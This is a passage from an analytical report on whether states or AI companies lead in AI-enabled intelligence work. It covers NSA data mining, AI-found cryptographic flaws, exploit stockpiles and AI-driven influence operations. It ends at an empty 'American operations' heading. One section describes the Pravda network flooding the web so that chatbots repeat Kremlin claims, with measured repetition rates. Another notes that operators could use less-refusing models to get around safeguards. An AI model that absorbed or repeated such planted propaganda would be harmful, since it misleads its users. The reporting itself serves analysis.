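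Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, told Ars Technica that the results would be far too optimistic if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training. Ars Technica also criticised how the NSA chose its sample, which contained about one in every 550 phone users. Most people with 100 contacts would have had none of them in the sample. The seven couriers, however, came from a connected group. If the NSA worked out contact patterns within the sample, the model could have learned to recognise people whose contacts were in the data, which would not help it find couriers in the full population.

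Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was one of the people who scored highly. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A journalist who interviews militants travels to the same places as a courier and talks to some of the same people, so more call records wouldn't necessarily have helped the model tell them apart.

An Ars Technica headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, but the slides don't show that anyone died because of its scores. A list of 4,400 people that includes several hundred couriers could give investigators a useful starting point. It would be disastrous to use it as a list of people to kill, because most of the people on it would not be couriers.

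SKYNET therefore supports only part of the case for a state lead. The NSA may well have been the first to search a whole country's phone records in this way, but its records of 55 million people included few confirmed couriers to learn from.

Much less is known about such systems in 2025 and 2026. The NSA publishes no accuracy figures, and the best-documented recent case is still Unit 8200, the Israeli unit that was training a language model on intercepted Arabic. In August 2025, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that the unit had stored a huge archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. No company could have collected these recordings itself, but the unit relied on Microsoft to store them. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

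Unlike SKYNET, a language model can summarise a month of someone's calls from such an archive, but a search for a few hundred couriers among millions of people would still be prone to false alarms.

### Why codebreaking is different

Most internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems, uses the problem of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography. Much of it uses lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems to be extremely hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer.

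The designs of these systems are public, so a researcher can look for weaknesses without intercepted messages. The researcher can often test an idea on a small version of the system or have a computer check the proof. These conditions resemble chess, where models can improve by practising against a reliable checker. Secret data, *D* in the earlier formula for a state's lead, adds close to nothing to this kind of research. General reasoning ability matters much more, and companies have the strongest general models.

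An early sign of this came in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature system that had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the system, which was still only a candidate, from the US standards process.

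### The results of late 2026

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against these methods. US standards had ruled out 1024-bit keys for government signatures more than a decade earlier, partly because experts thought a wealthy state might be able to break them. The findings therefore don't show that DeepMind could do anything an intelligence agency couldn't, though they are good evidence of what AI agents can do.

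Rumours of a bigger breakthrough spread later that month. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's information security agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early speculation came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were withholding "one or more bombshells".

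On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack that would need a quantum computer. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially, which is a large theoretical advance on the problems it applies to. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the new US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that the research doesn't threaten those systems (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

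Two days later, the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected systems in current use. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to switch. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

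The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. He told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and kept Britain's 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems.

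In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had separately discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed, but they don't affect the new US standards. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

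The statement names no algorithms. Press reports point to elliptic-curve cryptography, and the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break 2048-bit RSA. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November.

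### Did the NSA already know?

These events are strong evidence that AI companies can make important codebreaking discoveries without a state's secret data or help. Two companies did so within a few months, and the US and British governments took the results seriously. The two discoveries may be less independent than the word "separately" implies. "Replicated" could mean that OpenAI's researchers had heard that a weakness existed, which would have made it much easier to find. But that would hardly weaken the evidence, since Anthropic's researchers would still have found it first without OpenAI's help.

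Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA had found the weaknesses before the companies did. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States, and it guards its codebreaking successes very closely. If it had known about the weaknesses, it would have had good reason to stay silent and keep reading other people's messages, as agencies have done with earlier advances.

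The NSA's warning in December is also weak evidence of whether it already knew about the weaknesses, because the warning was about equally likely either way. If the agency learned of them from the companies, it would want to protect American systems. It would now want the same thing even if it had known for years, because other countries' models might soon find the weaknesses too.

Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new is better evidence, because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and one of the NSA's closest partners. But the NSA may not have shared such a valuable secret, and a British official who knew about it could not have told journalists.

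Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the NSA did know of the attack. In 2015 the NSA removed a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve from its list of approved algorithms, kept a larger curve and brought back RSA. It also advised suppliers that hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on adopting them. The NSA said it was responding to the threat from quantum computers, but Wang finds this hard to believe because quantum computers threaten RSA as well.

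Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. The earlier list allowed weaker algorithms for secret information and required stronger ones for top secret. The 2015 list had one standard for both, so the NSA also dropped the weaker versions of algorithms unrelated to elliptic curves. The return of RSA is harder to explain this way, although the NSA said that older systems were staying in use longer than it had planned. Wang's theory is possible, but it depends on inferring motives from decisions that have other plausible causes.

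Even if Wang is right, the NSA didn't necessarily have a lead in AI. The AI of 2015 couldn't do mathematics at this level, so the agency would almost certainly have relied on human mathematicians to find the weakness. Its lead would have been in codebreaking, and companies' models would have ended it, perhaps without anyone at the companies knowing it existed. Other secret mathematical leads could end the same way. Wang goes further, claiming that "there are no maths secrets anymore", but outsiders can't check this without knowing which secrets the models have failed to find.

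The NSA has also reacted privately, with efforts that *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens to "a secret regulatory regime". An agency might try to slow the companies down because it had fallen behind, or because it was ahead and wanted to protect its existing sources.

### Who can use a broken code

A company that finds a weakness in encryption has few intercepted messages to use it on, whereas intelligence agencies have archives of them, including messages they couldn't decrypt at the time. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, which is why it can call for an immediate change of encryption without claiming that the threat is imminent.

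The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Suppose information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, and an adversary will be able to break it in *z* years. Some of the information is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 15 years and switching to new encryption takes four, the old encryption has to last 19 years. Finishing the switch in one year would reduce that to 16, but it wouldn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

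The companies' disclosure may also have given the United States a temporary advantage. Its government learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and it has intercepted traffic and the legal authority to exploit the weaknesses against foreign targets. There is no public evidence that it has done so, or that the weaknesses are practical to exploit. If it does, a state will have been the first to use a capability that companies discovered, as the combination view would predict. Its opportunities will shrink as others change their encryption. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

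## Offensive cyber operations: exploit stockpiles, network access and frontier models

It is harder to tell who is ahead in hacking than in radar jamming or codebreaking. Spying on a foreign ministry's computers takes a way in, a means of staying there unnoticed, and people who know which files are worth stealing. AI companies' models have become very good at finding ways in, while intelligence agencies have decades of experience with the whole operation.

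### What a state brings and what a model brings

An exploit gets an attacker into a system, while an implant is software that the attacker leaves there to keep and use that access, for example to copy files or shut the system down. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that people sometimes confuse the two. A model can write an exploit in San Francisco, but an implant is useless until it is inside a particular foreign network.

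States also have spies, trained operators and legal authority. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, used four undisclosed flaws in Microsoft software. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the worm in. A frontier model might have found the flaws, but it couldn't have recruited a person with access to the plant.

A frontier model supplies a very large amount of skilled technical labour. It can read millions of lines of code, look for flaws, write exploits and work on many targets at once. To illustrate the possible scale, Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, gave Axios the example of training a model to "go hack an entire country". The military would already know which places to avoid, such as hospitals and schools. Novotny also said the command would never release a tool that works without human supervision.

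Finding new flaws is only part of hacking. Ablon and Bogart point out that many operations, perhaps most, use flaws that already have a fix, because the victims haven't installed it. Using a new exploit in a real operation also takes much more skill and infrastructure than finding the flaw, according to the essay *Cyber Superstorms*. The security firm TrustedSec considers Anthropic's Mythos very good at finding bugs and helpful for writing exploits, but thinks people fixate on this dramatic part of hacking and lose sight of what matters in practice.

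### How long secret exploits used to last

The best historical figures come from a private group of exploit developers that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. The group gave them data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone found the underlying flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

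The 5.7% figure seems too low. If a stockpile loses exploits at a constant rate and they last 6.9 years on average, it loses about 13.5% of them a year. The gap is probably partly because 5.7% is the median of yearly results that varied widely, so it doesn't reflect how high the worst years were. Over the whole 14 years, the overlap with outsiders' discoveries was 40%.

After finding a usable flaw, the developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers had other customers.

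These figures supported the case for keeping flaws secret. The overlap could be low because flaws are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, or because they are so hard to find that few people find any. Either way, an agency could keep an exploit for years with a fairly small risk that an enemy had it too.

However, BUSBY's exploits may not be typical of the NSA's, and the data end ten years ago. A later RAND study found a shorter average life, about 1,100 days, for flaws in IT infrastructure. It used the public catalogue of known flaws, which leaves out flaws that are still secret, so the true average could be longer.

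### How the US government decides what to disclose

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it or help fix it. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, its own country's hospitals and banks remain exposed. Since 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how U.S. agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. An agency sends a description of the flaw to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which include the CIA, Cyber Command and the State Department. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work, and they vote if they can't agree. If they choose disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw has seven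 business days to disclose it. If they withhold it, they reconsider every year, or sooner if they learn that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

The U.S. government's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. But the process exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms. It is also a policy, not a law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

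The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first official count in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, of which 29 were new to the process and ten had been withheld in earlier years. The report doesn't include the number of flaws the government withheld, and the intelligence agencies don't track how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed.

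The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. Judging by the 2023 figures, that share may include flaws it had used for years before disclosing them. Nobody outside government knows whether the number of withheld flaws stayed steady that year, but if it did, agencies must have withheld at least ten new flaws to replace the ten older ones they disclosed. They would then have disclosed at most 29 of 39 new flaws, or about 74%, at the first review.

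This process was built for dozens of flaws a year. In August 2026, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that an AI system from Google's security firm Mandiant had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days while helping one client. Officials can't debate each flaw for five days at that pace. In September, Michael Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, and Healey argued in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

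### EternalBlue

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to leak the NSA's hacking tools. The most damaging was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the group published the exploit in April. Many organisations still hadn't installed the fix when two attacks used the flaw to spread around the world. WannaCry locked computers in British hospitals and elsewhere in May, and NotPetya destroyed data at large companies in June.

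Flashpoint (2017) singled out the two attacks because they were destructive and spread quickly. Dark Reading (2017) links the leak to demands for more openness, which the government answered with the new charter that November.

A state can quickly lose a lead in exploits, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The agency had years to use the tool, but an exploit is a file, and anyone who gets a copy can use it. The weights of a model that is good at hacking carry the same risk, and a thief who copied them could make new exploits, which is worth more than having a set of old ones. An implant in a foreign ministry is harder to steal this way because it is useful only to someone who can control it.

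### What the models found in 2026

In about two years, AI went from finding almost no previously unknown software flaws to finding thousands. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, dates the first such discovery to 2024 and credits it to Google researchers. For most of 2025, developers reported such discoveries in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software. Anthropic then reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

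Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It later expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Software makers' experience supports much of Anthropic's account. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them, according to Schneier on Security. In April alone, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt. In a recorded meeting in May, a manager told an engineer that the model lived up to the hype. Those 231 bugs are about as many as the exploits BUSBY collected in 14 years, although a bug is not yet a working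 exploit.

Independent tests support this. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May that AI's ability to carry out hacking tasks by itself was doubling every 4.7 months, *Policy Pulse* reported. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. But laboratory tasks are a poor guide to how well a model would perform against a foreign network with alert defenders.

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before, so the number they exploited also doubled, to about 1,400. The count leaves out exploitation that nobody has noticed, which is the kind intelligence agencies prefer.

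Fixing software flaws is much slower than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list, which showed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix, though maintainers may have fixed others without the list showing it. Large companies can do better, as when Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

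The US government has set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that Gold Eagle's promises were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. *Policy Pulse* noted that the June executive order on model testing doesn't cover how flaws found by AI should reach defenders.

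### What is known about the NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA hasn't said publicly which models it uses, so most accounts of its work with Mythos come from anonymous sources.

In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model to particular tasks. The newspaper cited "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechSpot says it is unclear whether the engineers helped with live hacking or whether the agency was using Mythos in any active campaign. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) also calls the offensive use unconfirmed.

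Two months later, current and former officials gave The New York Times a more limited account, which Defense One relays. They said the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating whether the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The two reports may describe the same work, because "offensive cyber operations" could mean anything from looking for a weakness to breaking in and stealing files.

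If the Financial Times is right about the engineers, the arrangement supports the combination view. The NSA wanted the company's staff to help it get the most out of the model, and the company could not lawfully try the model on Chinese government networks itself.

The most dramatic claim came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June, he argued for compulsory testing of new models before release. According to Warner, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. People on social media were soon saying that AI had hacked the NSA.

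*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, summarises what officials told the Associated Press. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies found the flaws in authorised tests they ran together under Project Glasswing. An unnamed official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

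Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, quoted Warner in an article and later regretted not adding caveats. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that an official told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Joshi also thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

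According to all the accounts, US agencies tried Mythos on highly sensitive systems and it quickly found flaws. The accounts differ on whether it got into most of those systems, and the NSA has published no results. Officials had a reason to play down an embarrassing story, and Warner had a reason to tell it because it supported his case for compulsory testing.

Even if Warner's version is accurate, Anthropic might not have been able to break in by itself. The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet, so the testers presumably started with a connection that an outsider would have struggled to get. A foreign agency would need spies or existing implants to get the same access.

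### How fast a stockpile could shrink

Suppose an agency has 100 working exploits and loses them at a constant rate, with the average life of 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found. The number left after *t* years is

100 × e^(−*t*/6.9).

After two years, about 75 still work. If AI leads other people to the same flaws and triples the loss rate, the average life falls to 2.3 years, and about 42 still work after two years. The table adds a more extreme case and shows how many new exploits the agency would need each year to keep 100.

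| Loss rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | New exploits needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 87 | 75 | 48 | 14 |
| Three times higher | 65 | 42 | 11 | 43 |
| Ten times higher | 23 | 6 | 0 | 145 |

The higher rates are invented, but a constant rate fits the historical data fairly well. It predicts that a quarter of exploits last less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The actual figures are 1.5 and 9.5 years.

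There are good reasons to expect a higher loss rate. Ablon and Bogart suggested that BUSBY's discoveries seldom overlapped with public ones partly because BUSBY and public researchers searched in different ways. If the NSA and Microsoft both search with Mythos, they will often find the same flaws. AI also seems to find the kind of flaw that agencies value most. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing the types of flaw that people discover. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely to let attackers run their own code on someone else's machine.

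The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that companies could use AI to find and fix flaws continuously, leaving fewer for governments to exploit. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, notes that agencies which buy commercial hacking tools would then be competing with software makers' AI systems. The Cipher Brief predicts that sources of intelligence "will go dark" as companies repair flaws that states have kept for years.

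An agency may also lose several exploits at once. Ablon and Bogart thought a few spare exploits per target might be enough. If an agency has three for the same product, each with an independent 42% chance of lasting two years, there is an 80% chance that at least one lasts that long. But if the product's maker scans all its code with Mythos in one month, as Microsoft seems to have done with SharePoint, the agency could lose all three.

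A higher loss rate could lead agencies to use exploits sooner. At the historical rate, saving an exploit for next year makes sense if next year's target is worth at least 1.16 times as much as today's. At three times that rate, the target has to be worth at least 1.54 times as much. An online essay, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, gives several reasons why this might not lead to a rush of attacks. The best targets may be worth far more than ordinary ones, so waiting would still make sense. Agencies that expect to have a powerful flaw-finding model soon may also be less worried about losing old exploits. And the flaws Mythos finds may not be the ones skilled people have kept for years.

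### Why better models could also help the attacker

The last column of the table works in the agency's favour if it has a good model too. At a constant loss rate, a stockpile settles at

new exploits per year × average life in years.

If AI cuts the average life of an exploit to a third but triples the number of new ones, the agency still has 100. If production rises fivefold, it ends up with about 167. The exploits will be younger on average, and staff will have less time to make them reliable. But an agency seldom needs one particular flaw, and Ablon and Bogart advised attackers to build exploits for whatever flaws are easiest to find or most effective.

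Whether this can continue depends on how many flaws there are. If each new model finds only a few that the last one missed, there will eventually be none left to fix or exploit. If each model finds subtler flaws, it will give the agency that has it first something to exploit for a while. People and AI also keep making mistakes in new code, although companies can use AI to check the code before they release it.

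Slow repair also helps attackers, because anyone who separately finds a flaw that Anthropic has reported but nobody has fixed can still use it. Some flaws will never be fixed. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the maker has stopped updating the product, and an article abstract in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists unsupported old systems among the growing risks. Power stations and armies often keep equipment for decades, so an agency that targets them may lose fewer exploits than one that targets smartphones.

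The strongest reason to think states will keep an advantage is that many of them are already inside their targets' networks. Fixing a flaw stops people from entering through it, but doesn't remove implants already installed. The intruder may also have stolen passwords or found a second way in. An agency could therefore lose half its exploits in a year and keep nearly all its access to the networks it cares about most.

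That access isn't permanent either. Organisations replace their computers, and defenders can use AI to search for intruders as well as flaws. An agency that loses an implant needs a new exploit to get back in, so a smaller stockpile would reduce its access gradually, over years.

Other countries will get similar models soon. Semafor reported in June that the best open models were less than a year behind frontier ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a shorter gap. An agency with early access to a company's model has perhaps half a year before rivals can download something comparable. If it uses those months to install implants, it could still benefit from them after rivals catch up.

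### Who is ahead in each part of an operation

The table gives the most likely answer for late 2026. It separates widely used software from unusual equipment because anyone can get a copy of Windows, but a model can't examine a foreign army's radio network until someone obtains the hardware or its code.

| Part of an operation | Who is probably ahead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in widely used software | AI companies | Their models have found thousands, though agencies' totals are secret |
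| Finding flaws in unusual or military equipment | States | They can steal, capture or secretly buy it |
| Writing exploits | Unclear | Models do well on tests, while agencies know how to make exploits reliable in the field |
| Getting into a well-defended network | States, increasingly with companies' models | Spies, existing footholds and skilled operators |
| Staying there unnoticed | States | Years of experience with implants |
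| Attacking many targets at once | A state with a company's model | The model supplies the labour, and the state chooses the targets |
| Acting lawfully under the attacker's own law | States | Companies have no authority to break in |

The first row shows the most important change of 2026 and the one where secrecy matters most. The NSA could have found most of these flaws years ago and kept them secret. But then it would have had less reason to bring in Anthropic's engineers, and it should have fixed any weaknesses it already knew about in its own classified networks before Mythos found them.

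An agency could estimate how much of its stockpile is at risk by running a frontier model on software in which it already knows of secret flaws. Suppose it knows of 50 flaws in a product, and the model finds 300, including 10 of the 50. The model has found a fifth of the agency's flaws, which suggests that it has found a fifth of all the flaws, so the product has about 1,500. Even if the maker fixed all 300, the agency would keep 40 of its flaws and have about 1,160 others left to find. If the model instead found 45 of the 50, the estimated total would be only about 333, and the stockpile would be nearly worthless once the maker had fixed the flaws the model found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It underestimates the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others, which is probably true of software.

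The NSA may already have run this test and is unlikely to publish the result. The government could safely publish how many flaws it withholds each year, how long it keeps them, and how many it loses because someone else finds them. If the share lost each year rose from around 13% to 40% after April 2026, models would be eroding the stockpile at about the rate in the second row of the survival table. If the number of withheld flaws rose anyway, agencies would be replacing exploits faster than they lost them.

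## Military influence operations

Anyone with a chatbot can write propaganda, and advertisers have studied persuasion for about a century. Secret data and special equipment therefore seem to matter less for influence operations than for radar jamming or hacking. States are willing to use AI to persuade people covertly, but it's less clear that any of them is better at it than a company would be.

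### China's idea of cognitive-domain operations

Chinese military writers divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains. Cognitive-domain operations aim to change how an enemy's leaders, soldiers and public see a situation and what they decide to do. Many in China's armed forces increasingly expect AI translation and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to help them "win without fighting", according to The Diplomat (2024). The same article argues that technical limits still make such operations unlikely to win a war.

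In testimony to a US congressional commission, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), who studies Chinese military writings, distinguished targeted messages from tailored ones. Social media already lets propagandists target messages by choosing who sees them, and generative AI could make it easy to tailor a different message to each person. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also quoted a judgement that the main advance is in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". A fake account that has chatted about football for two years is more believable than one that posts only slogans, and language models could keep thousands of these more believable accounts going.

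Some of the preparation for influence operations is ordinary academic work. *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith, 2024) describes a master's thesis that translated a Vietnamese book on military culture. The student hoped to help China "better conduct cognitive domain operations against Vietnam". China's armed forces have also spent at least five years building collections of language data. This data might give them an advantage in military jargon, but general models already write fluent Vietnamese.

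China's armed forces have also asked suppliers for tools to make and detect deepfakes, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*. These requests are evidence of interest in the tools, but they don't show skill in using them. War on the Rocks argues that the real issue is whether AI has become part of Chinese doctrine and planning, and warns against imagining "mind control".

### The GoLaxy documents

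The most detailed public evidence of a Chinese system is a leaked set of internal files from the company GoLaxy, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University studied and later released as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The two researchers told Lawfare that the files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day. The system profiles a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities from their social media posts. It then produces content to suit that profile and spreads it through AI personas, according to the researchers' essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

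DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. But embassies and lobbyists also keep files on lawmakers, and the campaigns the researchers describe were aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Hong Kong campaign concerned the 2020 protests, when language models were far worse at conversation, so that campaign is poor evidence of what AI personas can do now.

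The published accounts don't establish how many people GoLaxy's personas reached or whether they changed anyone's mind. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the files include the company's own claims about what it could do for the Chinese government. A company seeking government contracts has a reason to exaggerate such claims. GoLaxy denies having built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals.

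It's also unclear how far this is a state capability. An institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and the researchers think it has worked with senior military and intelligence bodies. But Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. Private firms do much of this work in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes them as part of the Communist Party's system for censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

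### Russian operations

AI companies have seen parts of several Russian operations on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to fire. Claude refused the operator's request to name real people as militants, which was meant to get security forces to act against them. A state with its own open-weight model, or a version trained to refuse less, could avoid such refusals.

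Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group and that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to control. OpenAI found signs that Politology was also behind a campaign in Latin America that used ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). If both companies are right, people working for Russian intelligence were relying on accounts with two American companies. They would have had little reason to if Russia had a much better model for persuasion, although any operators with such a model wouldn't appear in these companies' records.

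*How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russia also uses Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war in Ukraine. Some of the content has a direct military purpose. Russian sources use AI-generated videos to claim control of places that Russian troops haven't taken, according to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026).

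### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some Russian propaganda may be meant for AI models as well as people. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, attracts few human readers but published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suspects that the network wants chatbots to absorb its claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5%. It suggested that chatbots cite the network mainly on topics that better sources barely cover. The two teams used different questions and chatbots, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

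Neither result shows that the network changed what a model learned in training. A chatbot with web search can repeat an article it has just found, and the company could stop this by blocking the site. A false claim learned in training would be harder to remove.

In a newer case, Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote a fake Israeli research institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that Meta found they had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic sites. Chatbots might give such papers more weight than an obscure news site, but the operators may simply have wanted to impress human readers.

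### American operations

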